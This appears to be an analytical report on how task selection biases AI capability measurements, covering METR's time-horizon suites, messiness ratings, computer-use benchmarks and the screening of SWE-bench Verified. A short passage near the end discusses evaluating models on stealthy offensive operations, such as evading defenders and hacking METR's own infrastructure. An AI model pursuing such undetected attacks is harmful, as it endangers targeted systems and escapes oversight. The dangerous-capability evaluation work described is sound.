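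The software did have some effect. On the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 both scored significantly higher with Vivaria, which suggests that its scaffold or prompts suited them better. But METR found significant differences on only three tasks, and it attributes most of the changes in horizons to the new tasks and to chance variation between runs. The switch to Inspect also can't explain the 35% fall for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, because METR tested it on the new tasks with Vivaria, before OpenAI withdrew the model.

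The change in the set of models hardly matters either. A straight line through the same seven models from the earlier table has a doubling time of about 174 days with the old estimates and 138 days with the new ones, which is also 21% shorter.

The new doubling time of 131 days lies inside the old 95% confidence interval of 129 to 211 days, but that doesn't mean changing the tasks had no effect. As METR points out, the interval describes how much the result might change with an entirely new set of tasks, and most of these tasks were in both suites. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it calls a natural result of adding tasks without rigid selection criteria.

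The added tasks seem to have been harder for GPT-4 and easier for GPT-5 than other tasks that take humans the same amount of time. Leaving them out had therefore made old models look too good and new ones not good enough, which understated growth. This is the opposite of the bias people worry about, in which evaluators overstate growth by keeping the kinds of task on which models improve fastest. Corrections to 53 existing tasks may explain part of the shift, but METR hasn't published a separate figure for their effect.

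Using estimated lengths for long tasks that lack human times can't explain most of the change in the growth rate. GPT-4 fails nearly all tasks of eight hours or more, so recording one of them as 8 hours or 16 hours barely changes its four-minute horizon. The estimates could still account for much of the rise in GPT-5's horizon, and they matter more for the trend since 2024, which excludes GPT-4.

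### Leaving out the public tasks

About 15% of the new suite is public, including all five of its RE-Bench tasks. A developer could have trained a model on the public tasks, even by accident, so in March 2026 METR recalculated the horizons from private tasks alone, in effect trying another inclusion rule.

Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5–10%, some up and some down, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from RE-Bench. On four RE-Bench tasks, the success rate rose between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 from 0% to 100%, 25% to 100%, 25% to 86% and 50% to 100%.

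This probably isn't cheating, though it looks like it. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorization in simple checks. RE-Bench tasks involve optimization, such as making a program run as fast as possible, and Opus 4.6 is unusually good at optimization in other tests too. METR considers the high scores legitimate and suspects that the drop just shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

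Nguyen and Fithian found a pattern that helps explain why. METR runs each model several times on each task. If those attempts were independent, METR's fitted curves would imply that all attempts succeed or all fail for about 60% of model-task pairs. The actual share is 83%. Repeating a task therefore adds little information, and a model that masters one new kind of task gains many successes at once.

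Changing the task list affects estimates of short-run growth much more than estimates of long-run growth. The best horizon rose from 214 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, a doubling time of about three and a half months. Using the private-task figure for Opus 4.6 instead gives a doubling time of about six months. When growth is measured from GPT-4 in March 2023, the same substitution lengthens the doubling time by only about a tenth.

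Statistical mistakes have mattered less than the change in tasks. Until March 2026, METR's calculation included an unintended penalty that made the fitted curves too shallow. Removing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The penalty affected both of January's suites, so it shouldn't have distorted the comparison between them much. METR considers the mix of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in its horizons, often a factor of two in each direction.

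### Choosing tasks just beyond current models

METR also selects tasks before any quality check, when it decides which ones to build. In a January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons, one of the original paper's main authors wrote that METR, like most benchmark makers, mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within one or two years. According to the note, METR tries to make the tasks equally fair to people and models, but selection bias remains possible.

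Building tasks this way makes sense because a task that every model solves, or that none will solve for a decade, costs money without helping to distinguish between models. But the rule can make growth look too fast. Suppose today's model solves 20% of a large pool of one-hour tasks, and a model two years from now will solve 60%. The builders try to pick tasks that today's model fails and the later model will solve. They guess imperfectly, so today's model solves 10% of the tasks they pick and the later model solves 80%.

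If the slope *β* is 1, a model's horizon is the task length multiplied by its odds of success. On the full pool of tasks, the horizon rises from 15 minutes (60 × 0.25) to 90 minutes (60 × 1.5), or 2.6 doublings. On the chosen tasks, it rises from 6.7 minutes to 4 hours, or 5.2 doublings. If the builders chose tasks this way at every task length, they would halve the measured doubling time.

METR's suite can't be as bad as that, because it combines tasks from different years, and METR wrote the SWAA tasks without running any models on them. But in the January revision, GPT-4's horizon fell and its successors' horizons rose. This rule would produce that pattern if the people who wrote the added tasks were aiming just beyond GPT-4's abilities. The same pattern would appear if the original tasks happened to be unusually easy for GPT-4. One way to tell these explanations apart would be to compare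 old and added tasks of equal length, model by model, and METR has released the data for both suites.

Results from other tests make it unlikely that METR's choices alone explain the recent acceleration. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January release, notes that the faster trend could be an artifact of the tasks, since METR measures coding and the labs concentrate on it. But it also finds that progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks, became about twice as fast in early 2024.

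This check is only partly independent. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers have focused their training and a program can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks that are harder to check. Other benchmarks can show that METR's coding tasks weren't unusual, but not how METR's preference for checkable tasks affects the trend if those benchmarks were built with the same preference.

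### When twice as long isn't twice as hard

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. If that were exactly right, a suite's mix of 10-minute and 10-hour tasks would matter little, because both would lie on the same curve. Nguyen and Fithian tested the assumption in October 2026 on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems.

They used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that works out how able the students are and how hard the questions are from the same set of answers. In the simpler of their two models, an AI system's chance *p* of solving a task of human length *t* follows

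log(p / (1 − p)) = a − β × f(log₂ t)

Here *a* is the system's ability, and *f* converts the time a task takes humans into its difficulty for AI. In the baseline model, *f* is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian allow *f* to curve but never decrease, and use the same *f* for every system. Their fuller model also allows tasks of equal length to differ in difficulty and accounts for similarities between tasks in the same family.

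The fitted *f* is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. To check whether the bend was real, the models were repeatedly fitted to four fifths of the task families and used to predict results on the rest. Both models beat the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy, with most of the gain coming from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For some of these systems, the new horizon falls outside METR's 95% confidence interval.

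Both versions of GPT-4 are in that range. Where success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer, a small change in success rate changes the horizon a lot. If a model succeeds on 60% of 2-minute tasks and 45% of 30-minute tasks, its success rate drops to 50% at about 12 minutes. If its success rate were five points lower at every length, it would drop to 50% at about 5 minutes, shortening the horizon by about 60%. If its success rate instead fell from 75% to 25% over the same lengths, losing five points would shorten the horizon by only about a quarter.

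This may plausibly explain why GPT-4's horizon changed so much in January, though nobody has tested it. Fitting a straight line to a curved relationship adds to the problem, because the best fit depends on how many tasks lie in each part of the range. Adding tasks of one length can therefore change a model's horizon even if its ability hasn't changed. A trend that starts in 2023 has GPT-4 as its first point, so it starts where horizons are least reliable.

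This criticism doesn't undermine the exponential growth, which Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute. They fitted their models without using release dates. When they plotted each system's ability instead of its horizon, and rescaled the numbers to fit METR's chart, the two charts were nearly identical (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). METR's chart therefore seems to track ability well even where its labels in minutes are doubtful.

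Nguyen and Fithian warn that the nearly straight relationship between estimated difficulty and human time may not continue past the current limit of about 30 hours. If a 200-hour task is hardly harder for AI than a 30-hour one, perhaps because it splits into many shorter pieces, models would pass through almost three doublings of task length with very little improvement. If difficulty instead rose unusually steeply, growth would seem to stall while models kept getting better. They say that a plot of estimated difficulty against human time will reveal either problem, but checking the fit of a straight-line model won't.

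### The November 2026 suite

METR had little choice but to add longer tasks. Cotra counted 19 tasks longer than eight hours in the suite METR was using in early 2026, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once. She guessed that time horizons on this kind of software task would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure them.

After Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks in November, METR's estimate of the doubling time was about 3.6 months, or roughly 110 days. That is between January's figures for models since 2023 (131 days) and models since 2024 (89 days), so it doesn't by itself indicate that progress has sped up or slowed down since January. It is also a poorer test of the task list's effect than the January comparison, because newer models were added along with the new tasks. Newsroom America gives four months as the doubling time in the original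 plot, but METR's headline figure in 2025 was seven months, and four is closer to the later estimates for recent models.

In every version of the task suite, horizons grow roughly exponentially, and recent growth is faster than the average since 2019. The seven models in the table of old and new horizons also rank in the same order on both earlier suites, from the first GPT-4 to Opus 4.5.

The trend's starting year affects a forecast more than the January revision did. METR counts a month of work as 167 hours, which is about five doublings beyond Opus 4.5's horizon in January. Using the trend since 2023, models would reach that length in 2.2 years on the old suite and 1.8 years on the new one. On the new suite, the forecast is 2.7 years using the trend since 2019 and 1.2 years using the trend since 2024.

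## Tasks limited to a text terminal and automatic scoring

All 73 tasks that METR added in January 2026 came from HCAST, which already supplied most of the suite's longer tasks. According to Kwa and colleagues, a person or a model can complete every HCAST task by editing text through a command line (a window for typing instructions to a computer), and a program grades the result. Comparing the old and new suites therefore couldn't show how models do on work that needs a mouse or a human judge, because neither suite had any.

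### The work that these rules leave out

METR kept mostly to text because the leading models of the time handled text better than images. Its scaffold let a model run Python code and Bash command-line instructions, and the human testers had the same tools. Leaving out tasks that need a mouse is fair in one sense, since a model without one would fail them however well it understood the screen. But METR chose text partly because it suited the models, so they would probably do worse on the excluded tasks.

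Automatic scoring limits what a task can require. A program can check whether code gives the right output or runs 30 times faster than before, but not whether a report is convincing. Kwa and colleagues say that automatic scoring restricts the format of solutions, which makes tasks less open-ended and reduces the need for sensible value judgments.

The simplest of the real issues from METR's own software project was to write short comments in ten files, which took the maintainers less than five minutes. Models failed it in all 30 attempts. Comments don't affect what a program does, so a test that runs the program gives the same result whether the comments are excellent, wrong or missing, while a human reviewer would notice the difference at once.

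| Kind of work | In METR's original suite |
|---|---|
| Graphical interfaces | No task needs a mouse, and most need no vision |
| Working with or against other agents | None |
| Making a scarce resource last | No SWAA tasks, few HCAST tasks |
| Surroundings that change by themselves | Rare |
| Results that only a person can judge | None |
| Knowledge built up on the job | Little needed |

The last row covers what Kwa and colleagues call context, meaning information that experienced employees use but that isn't in the instructions. A maintainer fixing a bug remembers earlier bugs in the same program and knows whether the organization wants a quick patch or a thorough repair. METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas people usually need to collaborate on projects that last for months. In its January note, METR asks whether an AI with a three-year time horizon could replace a person on a three-year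 project if it got the same feedback from a manager, or could do the person's job entirely alone. METR concludes that the question has no right answer, because no task in the suite involves exchanges with a person.

The choice of pass mark also affects estimates based on automatic scoring. Some scoring programs give partial credit, which METR converts into success or failure. When Kwa and colleagues used the partial scores directly, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon rose from 59 minutes to nearly two hours. They think this overstates recent models' abilities, because an average score of 50% is easier to reach than matching a person half the time.

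Task writers apply both rules before they write anything, so there are no rejected candidates to count, and the share of tasks they exclude is unknown. Evidence about bias has to come from comparing different kinds of task.

### The messiness study

Kwa and colleagues made the first such comparison within their own suite. They listed 16 "messiness" factors that they expected to be common in real work and to make tasks harder for AI. Two contractors and one METR researcher rated whether each factor was present in each HCAST and RE-Bench task. A task's messiness score is the number of factors present.

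A task is "resource limited" if success depends on wisely using something that can't be replaced, such as a fixed number of queries to a checking program. A task allows irreversible mistakes if a tester at the 20th percentile of people with the right background would have a more than 20% chance of permanently lowering the achievable score during the first half of the work. Other factors include novelty, real-time coordination and an environment that changes even when the AI does nothing.

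The mean messiness score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, higher than any task in the suite.

They then compared each task's actual success rate with the rate they would predict from its length. Each additional factor lowered success by about 8 percentage points, and messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that length left unexplained. (The paper defines the shortfall as a difference in one place and as a fraction of the predicted rate in another. From a predicted 50%, one more factor would leave 42% under the first definition and 46% under the second. The graph of this result uses the first.)

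Transcripts from the same paper suggest why. Two of the hardest tasks for their length required models to guess a hidden function when every probe was penalized, and models struggled to tell whether their answers were right. In another task, the instructions mentioned a software manual, but models guessed at the commands and opened the manual only after an error.

The 8-point figure probably overstates the effect of messiness in general. Kwa and colleagues chose the messiness factors partly because current models seemed to struggle with them, and they warn that the adjustment may work less well for models released much earlier or later.

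On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the cleaner half of the suite. This is good evidence that models weren't improving only on the cleanest tasks. By the formula for bias, if the gap in success rates between two groups of tasks stays constant, leaving one group out doesn't distort the measured improvement.

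It is much weaker evidence about work outside the suite. If scores are spread fairly evenly around 3.2, typical tasks in the two halves differ by only about three factors. The straight line also can't extend to very messy work. A research paper with 12 factors has about nine more than the average task, so for a model that succeeds on 60% of average tasks, the line would give an impossible success rate of about −11%.

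Success rates follow an S-shaped curve, so progress on very messy work could stay invisible for a long time. Suppose that a model's time horizon rises from 15 minutes to 90 and that the slope *β* is 1. Its success on ordinary one-hour tasks, like those in the suite, rises from 20% to 60%. If heavy messiness lowers success as much as making a task 30 times longer, success on very messy one-hour tasks, which the suite excludes, rises only from about 1% to 5%, even though the time horizon has grown sixfold for both kinds of task. Similar gains on moderately messy tasks don't show whether the time horizon for very messy tasks is shorter by a constant factor or is hardly growing at all.

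Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's main result should have been that no model exceeded 30% success on the messiest half of the tasks, because those tasks are the most realistic. The point about realism is reasonable, but the 30% figure can't apply to short messy tasks, where success had risen by 40 points. Messier tasks also tend to be longer, so part of the low score reflects length, which the time horizon already accounts for.

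### Visual computer use

To look beyond software, METR collected published results from nine benchmarks. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* reports 50% horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in 2025 for science questions, mathematics contests and programming, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. The main benchmark for visual computer use is OSWorld, in which the model sees screenshots and operates ordinary programs with a mouse and keyboard.

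The largest difference between domains that METR found on the benchmarks, a factor of 40 to 100, was for visual computer use, which the command-line rule excludes. Computer use improved at a similar rate to the other domains but was about two years behind. The factor and the lag are consistent, since 40 to 100 is between 5.3 and 6.6 doublings, which take 21 to 27 months at one doubling every four months. A suite without visual tasks would therefore greatly overstate how capable models are across computer work in general, but its estimate of the growth rate would be about right.

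METR's data for OSWorld are much rougher than those for its own software suite, where it had a result for every model on every task and timed human attempts at most tasks. For OSWorld, it had only overall scores. It took human times from demonstrations and lengthened them to account for people's 72% success rate.

METR had only an overall score, so it couldn't measure how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. It assumed the average rate from its software suite, where the odds of failure grow about 1.8-fold with each doubling of length. If a model solves 10% of tasks that take people two minutes, METR's assumption gives a horizon of about 10 seconds. If the odds of failure actually grow 3.3-fold per doubling, the horizon is 34 seconds. The gap could therefore easily be wrong by a factor of about three, but an error of that size wouldn't remove a 40-fold difference.

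OSWorld attributes 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. If clicking causes most of the failures, improving it could close the gap much faster than the trend suggests. METR doubts that clicking fully explains the poor results, because models also did badly on WebArena, a benchmark that gives them the underlying text of web pages.

METR still cited the range of 40 to 100 in January 2026, but it came from the same study, whose computer-use figures date from March 2025. If both trends had continued, the ratio would be unchanged, and computer use would reach coding's early-2025 level in early 2027. These figures don't show whether newer models have narrowed the gap, so the 2025 ratio may not apply to models at the end of 2026.

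Growth rates varied more in other domains. Tesla's self-driving software improved with a doubling time of only about 20 months. METR also warns that people may build benchmarks in areas where they expect progress soon, in which case a survey of benchmarks would miss the slow areas. The comparison also omits most physical work, such as laboratory work.

### Why gradable tasks resemble training

An automatically scored test task consists of instructions, some starting files and a scoring program. Reinforcement learning requires the same three things, so a developer can train a model on an identical task by using the score as a reward instead of a measurement.

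Keeping the test tasks secret prevents a model from memorizing their answers, but the developer can still build thousands of similar exercises. A model that has practised fixing small, self-contained programs with clear tests will be good at similar secret tasks. That skill is genuine, but an evaluator would be wrong to assume that the model is equally good at work that developers can't easily turn into exercises.

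A lead author on METR's time-horizon paper argued in the January note that to build gradable tasks that don't overestimate real-world performance at all, METR would have to make more realistic training settings than the AI companies do. This is hard because the companies are trying to do the same thing with far more money. METR's cross-domain study gives a similar reason for expecting benchmarks to be easier than real work: they are cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to train on.

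There is some evidence that what developers train models on affects how fast measured capabilities grow. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark on which models work without external tools, and suggests this is because recent reinforcement learning hasn't concentrated on that setup. The data cover only about a year before reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) arrived, so an acceleration could easily have gone undetected. But if Epoch AI's explanation is right, models improve quickly on tasks that can be scored automatically only when developers also train on that type of task.

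The messiness study can't test for this problem. Its messy and clean tasks all had to be automatically scorable, so developers could have trained on tasks similar to either kind. Equal progress on the messy and clean halves may just mean that training helped with both.

### Work that people graded

In November 2026 METR added tasks that no program could score, including the two from Newsroom America's summary mentioned earlier. Models failed to design an AI evaluation that METR's staff considered useful for their own research, and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

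The philosophy task helps to separate the two rules. It consists entirely of text, so a model's weakness there can't come from having to use a mouse or vision. In computer use, by contrast, a program can often check whether the model changed the right setting or saved the right file. Both rules therefore seem to exclude work that is harder for models, but for different reasons.

Models' performance at designing evaluations also gives some indication of progress. METR rated it "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, and now rates Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". METR still wouldn't use any of the designs, so the bar must be lower than being fit for use. The improvement is real, but nobody can convert two verbal ratings into a doubling time or tell whether progress is faster or slower than on coding.

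The standard may also have been too strict. METR's researchers presumably reject many of their own ideas for evaluations, so a fair comparison would need proposals from people given the same instructions and similar time, and graders who didn't know who wrote each proposal. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, notes that there are few judgment tasks and that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. Matt Putz of METR described such work as "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

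AI companies can also measure how often their models complete work that employees assign. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how its coding agents speed up AI research and where they still do badly. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model. All of this is computer work inside one company, and much of it is coding, so test results don't reliably carry over even within coding.

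A 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50% time horizon of about two and a half hours, if success falls with length as it does in METR's suite. On METR's tasks, the latest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish work that takes a person about a 40-hour week, which is some 16 times as long. The comparison is crude, and the two figures may come from different models, but a gap that large is hard to explain by measurement error alone.

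Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates larger gaps at 80% success, with horizons based on benchmarks 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes these gaps partly to selection, because automatically scored benchmarks favour clearly defined tasks. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted, which would mean that the gap is widening.

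The benchmark figures in this comparison are Naam's conversions of Epoch Capabilities Index scores into METR-style hours, not METR measurements. One of the resulting 80% horizons is 26.7 hours, and METR considers even its own measurements unreliable beyond 16 hours. Four months is also a short period for judging a trend.

Tasks that nobody could complete are another problem, which Naam lists among critics' objections. METR removes most such tasks by requiring a human success, but employees may assign them without knowing. Suppose 15% of assigned tasks are impossible. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, a model must then succeed on 94% of the possible ones. With a slope of 1, that makes its 80% horizon a quarter as long as it would be without the impossible tasks, and its 50% horizon 30% shorter. Impossible tasks could therefore account for a good part of the gap at 80%, but very little of the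 16-fold gap at 50%.

The rest of the gap could come from missing context, unclear goals or stricter human grading. The data don't separate these causes, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole gap to automatic scoring. Still, the suite appears to overstate the length of ordinary research tasks a model can finish, probably by about a factor of ten.

### When the feared activity is textual and checkable

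These limits cause little bias when the dangerous activity itself is done in a terminal and its success is easy to check. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can find a security hole and write code to exploit it has no reason to include philosophy or slide design. Those tasks aren't part of the capability being estimated, so leaving them out doesn't create selection bias. Speeding up the code that trains a new AI model is similar, because the speed is easy to measure.

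When the concern is a specific danger, a test is more relevant if its tasks are easy to train on. If developers can train a model to exploit software, it may become dangerous at that sooner than at anything else, and an average score across all office work would hide the danger. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes MirrorCode, a benchmark built with Epoch AI in which agents recreate complex programs without seeing the source code. Agents can already complete versions of this task that would take people weeks. That result matters for concerns about automated programming, even if the same agents design evaluations badly.

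A human partner can also do what the model can't. A criminal can click through a website or choose a victim and leave only the technical steps to the AI. In Gekker and colleagues' example, the power-station developers already had access to the network and lacked only the skill to move through it unnoticed.

But the argument is weaker when it comes to going unnoticed. METR found agents significantly weaker on challenges that required strategic judgment, stealth and modelling an adversary, based partly on eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure. A program can in principle check some of this, such as whether an alarm went off. It is much harder to build a test that includes a defender who notices something odd and changes tactics. METR's original tasks had no opponents, and very few of them seriously penalized a single mistake.

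For a model acting alone, one weak step can matter more than several strong ones. If an operation has five technical steps and the model succeeds at each 90% of the time, it completes all five 59% of the time. Adding a step that requires judgment, at which the model succeeds 20% of the time, lowers that figure to 12%. A test suite that covers only the technical steps would overstate the model's chance of completing the operation by a factor of five. The model could improve its chance by trying repeatedly, but only if the failed attempts go unnoticed.

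AI research tasks also vary in how easily they can be scored automatically. A program can measure whether a change makes training faster, but it may take months to find out whether a new research direction was worth choosing. A command-line suite tests the ability to speed up training fairly well but hardly tests the ability to choose research directions, so its scores could be adequate evidence about automated engineering but poor evidence about whether AI systems can run a research programme by themselves.

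## Removing faulty coding tasks from SWE-bench

Evaluators can take automatically scored coding tasks from the history of real software projects, where somebody has already described a problem, fixed it and added a test for the fix. SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, was built this way. In 2024 OpenAI hired developers to screen SWE-bench for faulty tasks and threw out more than two thirds of the tasks they reviewed. GPT-4o's score on the screened version was double its score on the original.

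### From a merged fix to a test task

To build *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) to 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that the projects' maintainers had merged into the code, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without the fix, and dropped any candidate where no test went from failing to passing or where the software failed to install or run. That left 2,294 tasks, about 2.5% of the pull requests.

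The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and edits the code without seeing the tests. A program then runs the tests that failed before the original fix and passed after it, to check that the problem is gone. It also runs tests that passed both before and after the fix, to check that nothing else broke. The model solves the task only if its code passes all of these tests. The best model in 2023, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

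These rules ensure that a person has solved each problem, but not that anyone could pass the tests from the issue text alone. In one task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user reports that a function ignores one of its settings and asks whether they are missing something. A model given only this issue has almost no chance of passing, because the tests require it to add a warning that the setting will be removed in a later version, in the exact words the developers agreed on while discussing the fix.

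### Screening 1,699 tasks

OpenAI used SWE-bench under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking severe risks from its models. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the ability to complete software tasks without human help was a key part of the "Medium" risk level for model autonomy. Impossible tasks in the benchmark would make a model look less autonomous than it was.

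OpenAI had noticed unclear issue descriptions in SWE-bench, tests that rejected correct solutions, and environments so hard to set up that tests could fail whatever the model did. It asked 93 developers with Python experience to review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. They scored each task from 0 to 3 on two problems, an unclear description and tests that would reject valid solutions. A score of 2 or 3 meant that the task should be removed. The developers also estimated how long the task would take to solve if it had no faults, and could report any other serious problem. OpenAI dealt with the environments separately, by working with the SWE-bench team to build new testing software that runs tasks in containers, which package everything a program needs.

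Three developers reviewed each task, and any one of them could have it removed. They flagged 38.3% of tasks for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. OpenAI removed 68.3% of tasks in total, including some with other problems, so at least 31% had both faults. About 540 tasks passed. To form the final set of 500, called SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI kept as many of the longer tasks as it could and drew the rest at random.

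If each developer wrongly objects to one sound task in five, and they err independently, a sound task has only a 51% chance of surviving three reviews under the one-objection rule. OpenAI says the filter was probably too strict, but accepts this in order to be confident in the tasks that remain. The filter therefore made a valid correction by removing faulty tasks, but it also introduced selection by removing sound ones.

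### Why GPT-4o's score doubled

With the best open-source scaffold that OpenAI tried, GPT-4o solved 16% of the original tasks and 33.2% of the screened ones. To some extent, the screening simply made the test easier. The developers estimated that 77.8% of the tasks they reviewed would take less than an hour, compared with 91% of those in Verified. If OpenAI kept every longer task that passed, the screening removed about 88% of the tasks over an hour and 63% of the shorter ones.

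But this shift can't explain much of the rise. Even if GPT-4o had solved none of the longer tasks in the original set, and therefore 20.6% of the shorter ones, raising the share of shorter tasks to 91% would bring its score to only 18.7%, which accounts for less than three of the 17 points.

OpenAI also compared scores, averaged across scaffolds, within four levels of difficulty, which would detect a shift towards very short tasks too. If a new set merely contains more easy tasks, the score within each level should stay the same. OpenAI found roughly this for SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set that Jimenez and colleagues had made easier on purpose. In Verified, scores rose within levels, most clearly in the two easiest, which have the most tasks. So most of the rise came from removing tasks that were harder for GPT-4o than their estimated length suggests.

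Impossible tasks fit that description, but so do sound tasks with vague instructions, because the developers rated each task's difficulty as if nothing were wrong with it. GPT-4o's scores of 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on Verified give a rough idea of the mixture. If Verified is representative of the tasks that passed, GPT-4o must have solved about 8% of the rejected ones (0.317 × 33.2% + 0.683 × 8% ≈ 16%). The rejected tasks can't all have been impossible, because GPT-4o would then have scored about 50% on Verified.

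If each rejected task was either impossible or as easy as the ones OpenAI kept, then about a quarter of the rejected tasks were sound, and GPT-4o's 33% on Verified is the right score. If instead half of the rejected tasks were sound but harder than the ones kept, GPT-4o's true score on all the sound tasks was about 24%. Its score on the original set would then have been eight points too low, and its score on Verified nine points too high.

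Either way, the original set underestimated GPT-4o, since tasks like the scikit-learn one lower any model's score. The filter corrected this but may have raised the score too much. The published comparison covers only GPT-4o, so it can't show whether the screening also changed measured growth.

*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) gives a reason to expect some overshoot. The reviewers also removed loosely described issues that someone with more context might have solved, and such issues are common in real work. Even before the screening, the requirement that a fix change the project's tests had favoured small, isolated bugs. In Verified, 87% of tasks are bug fixes, and the original fixes for the shortest group of tasks changed five lines on average.

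### METR's trend on the screened tasks

Verified is the set of bug fixes on which Kwa and colleagues measured a 70-day doubling time. The first version of their paper gives 104 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks, where the later version gives 143. The 50% horizons of the six models they compared were:

| Model | METR's tasks | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
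| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.6 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 18.2 minutes | 5.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 29.0 minutes | 16.9 minutes |
| o1 | 39.2 minutes | 51.2 minutes |

The two sets give roughly the same horizon for o1. Growth is faster on Verified because the two weakest models' horizons are seven to eight times shorter there.

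METR's explanation is that the developers' time estimates were too low for the easiest tasks. The developers had only sorted tasks into four time ranges. Kwa and colleagues assigned each task the geometric mean of its range's two ends, so every task in the "under 15 minutes" group got a length of 3.9 minutes. METR's contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four of these tasks, a geometric mean of 33. Two tasks from the one-to-four-hour group took them between two and three hours each, close to the assumed 120 minutes. The contractors' unfamiliarity with the code, rather than bad estimates, may explain part of the gap.

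The explanation is easily large enough to close the gap between a doubling time of 70 days and METR's 104. The long group is 4.9 doublings above the short group by the estimates (3.9 to 120 minutes) but only two by the contractors' times (33 to 132 minutes). If the same compression applied across the whole range, the doubling time would rise from 70 days to about 170. Six tasks are far too few to trust that number, but a much smaller correction would be enough. The two shortest horizons are also extrapolations, because no task in the set has a recorded length below 3.9 minutes.

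METR later examined a different weakness, that code can pass the tests without being good enough to merge. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a human or an AI had written them. They would have merged only about half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for the fact that they also rejected 32% of the original human fixes. On average, the success rate was 24 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than when scored automatically. Screening had mostly targeted tests that were too strict and did little about tests that missed problems.

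METR doesn't treat this as a limit on what the models can do, because the models had one attempt and no feedback, and many rejections were about style. Success by the maintainers' standard also grew 9.6 points a year more slowly, but that result is weak. With only the leading models included, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.

### The tasks that models still failed

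In the six months before February 2026, the best score on Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found that 59.4% had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible:

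- 35.5% had tests that demanded particular details of implementation, so that many correct solutions failed.
- 18.8% had tests for functions that the description never asked for.
- 5.1% had other problems.

In one of these tasks, the tests load a function called "get_annotation". The description doesn't mention that name, so a correct fix that gives the function another name fails.

OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model often failed, which are more likely to be faulty. The 59% of audited tasks that it found faulty comes to 82 tasks, or 16% of Verified. In 2025, Brand and Denain had estimated that 5–10% of Verified was faulty, after judging 14 of 40 particularly hard tasks invalid. METR's maintainers found that the tests had rejected a valid fix on only one of 27 issues. But they were checking failures by models from 2024 and 2025, some much weaker than o3, and weak models mostly fail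 because their code is wrong.

Those 82 tasks create a false ceiling of about 84%, the score of a model that solves every sound task and none of the faulty ones. They lower weaker models' scores by less. A model that solves a third of the sound tasks loses about five points, while one that solves nearly all of them loses 16.

A ceiling on scores also makes progress look smaller. The published scores show the best models' failure rate falling by about a quarter in those six months, from 25.1% to 19.1%. If those models solved none of the 82 faulty tasks, their failure rate on the sound tasks fell by more than two thirds, from 10.4% to 3.2%.

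Aggarwal and Hu (2026) used two AI models as judges to search all 500 tasks for over-strict tests in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*. Both judges flagged 117 tasks (23%), including 13% of the tasks with fixes of under 15 minutes and 58% of those with fixes of over an hour. The 30 best public submissions solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

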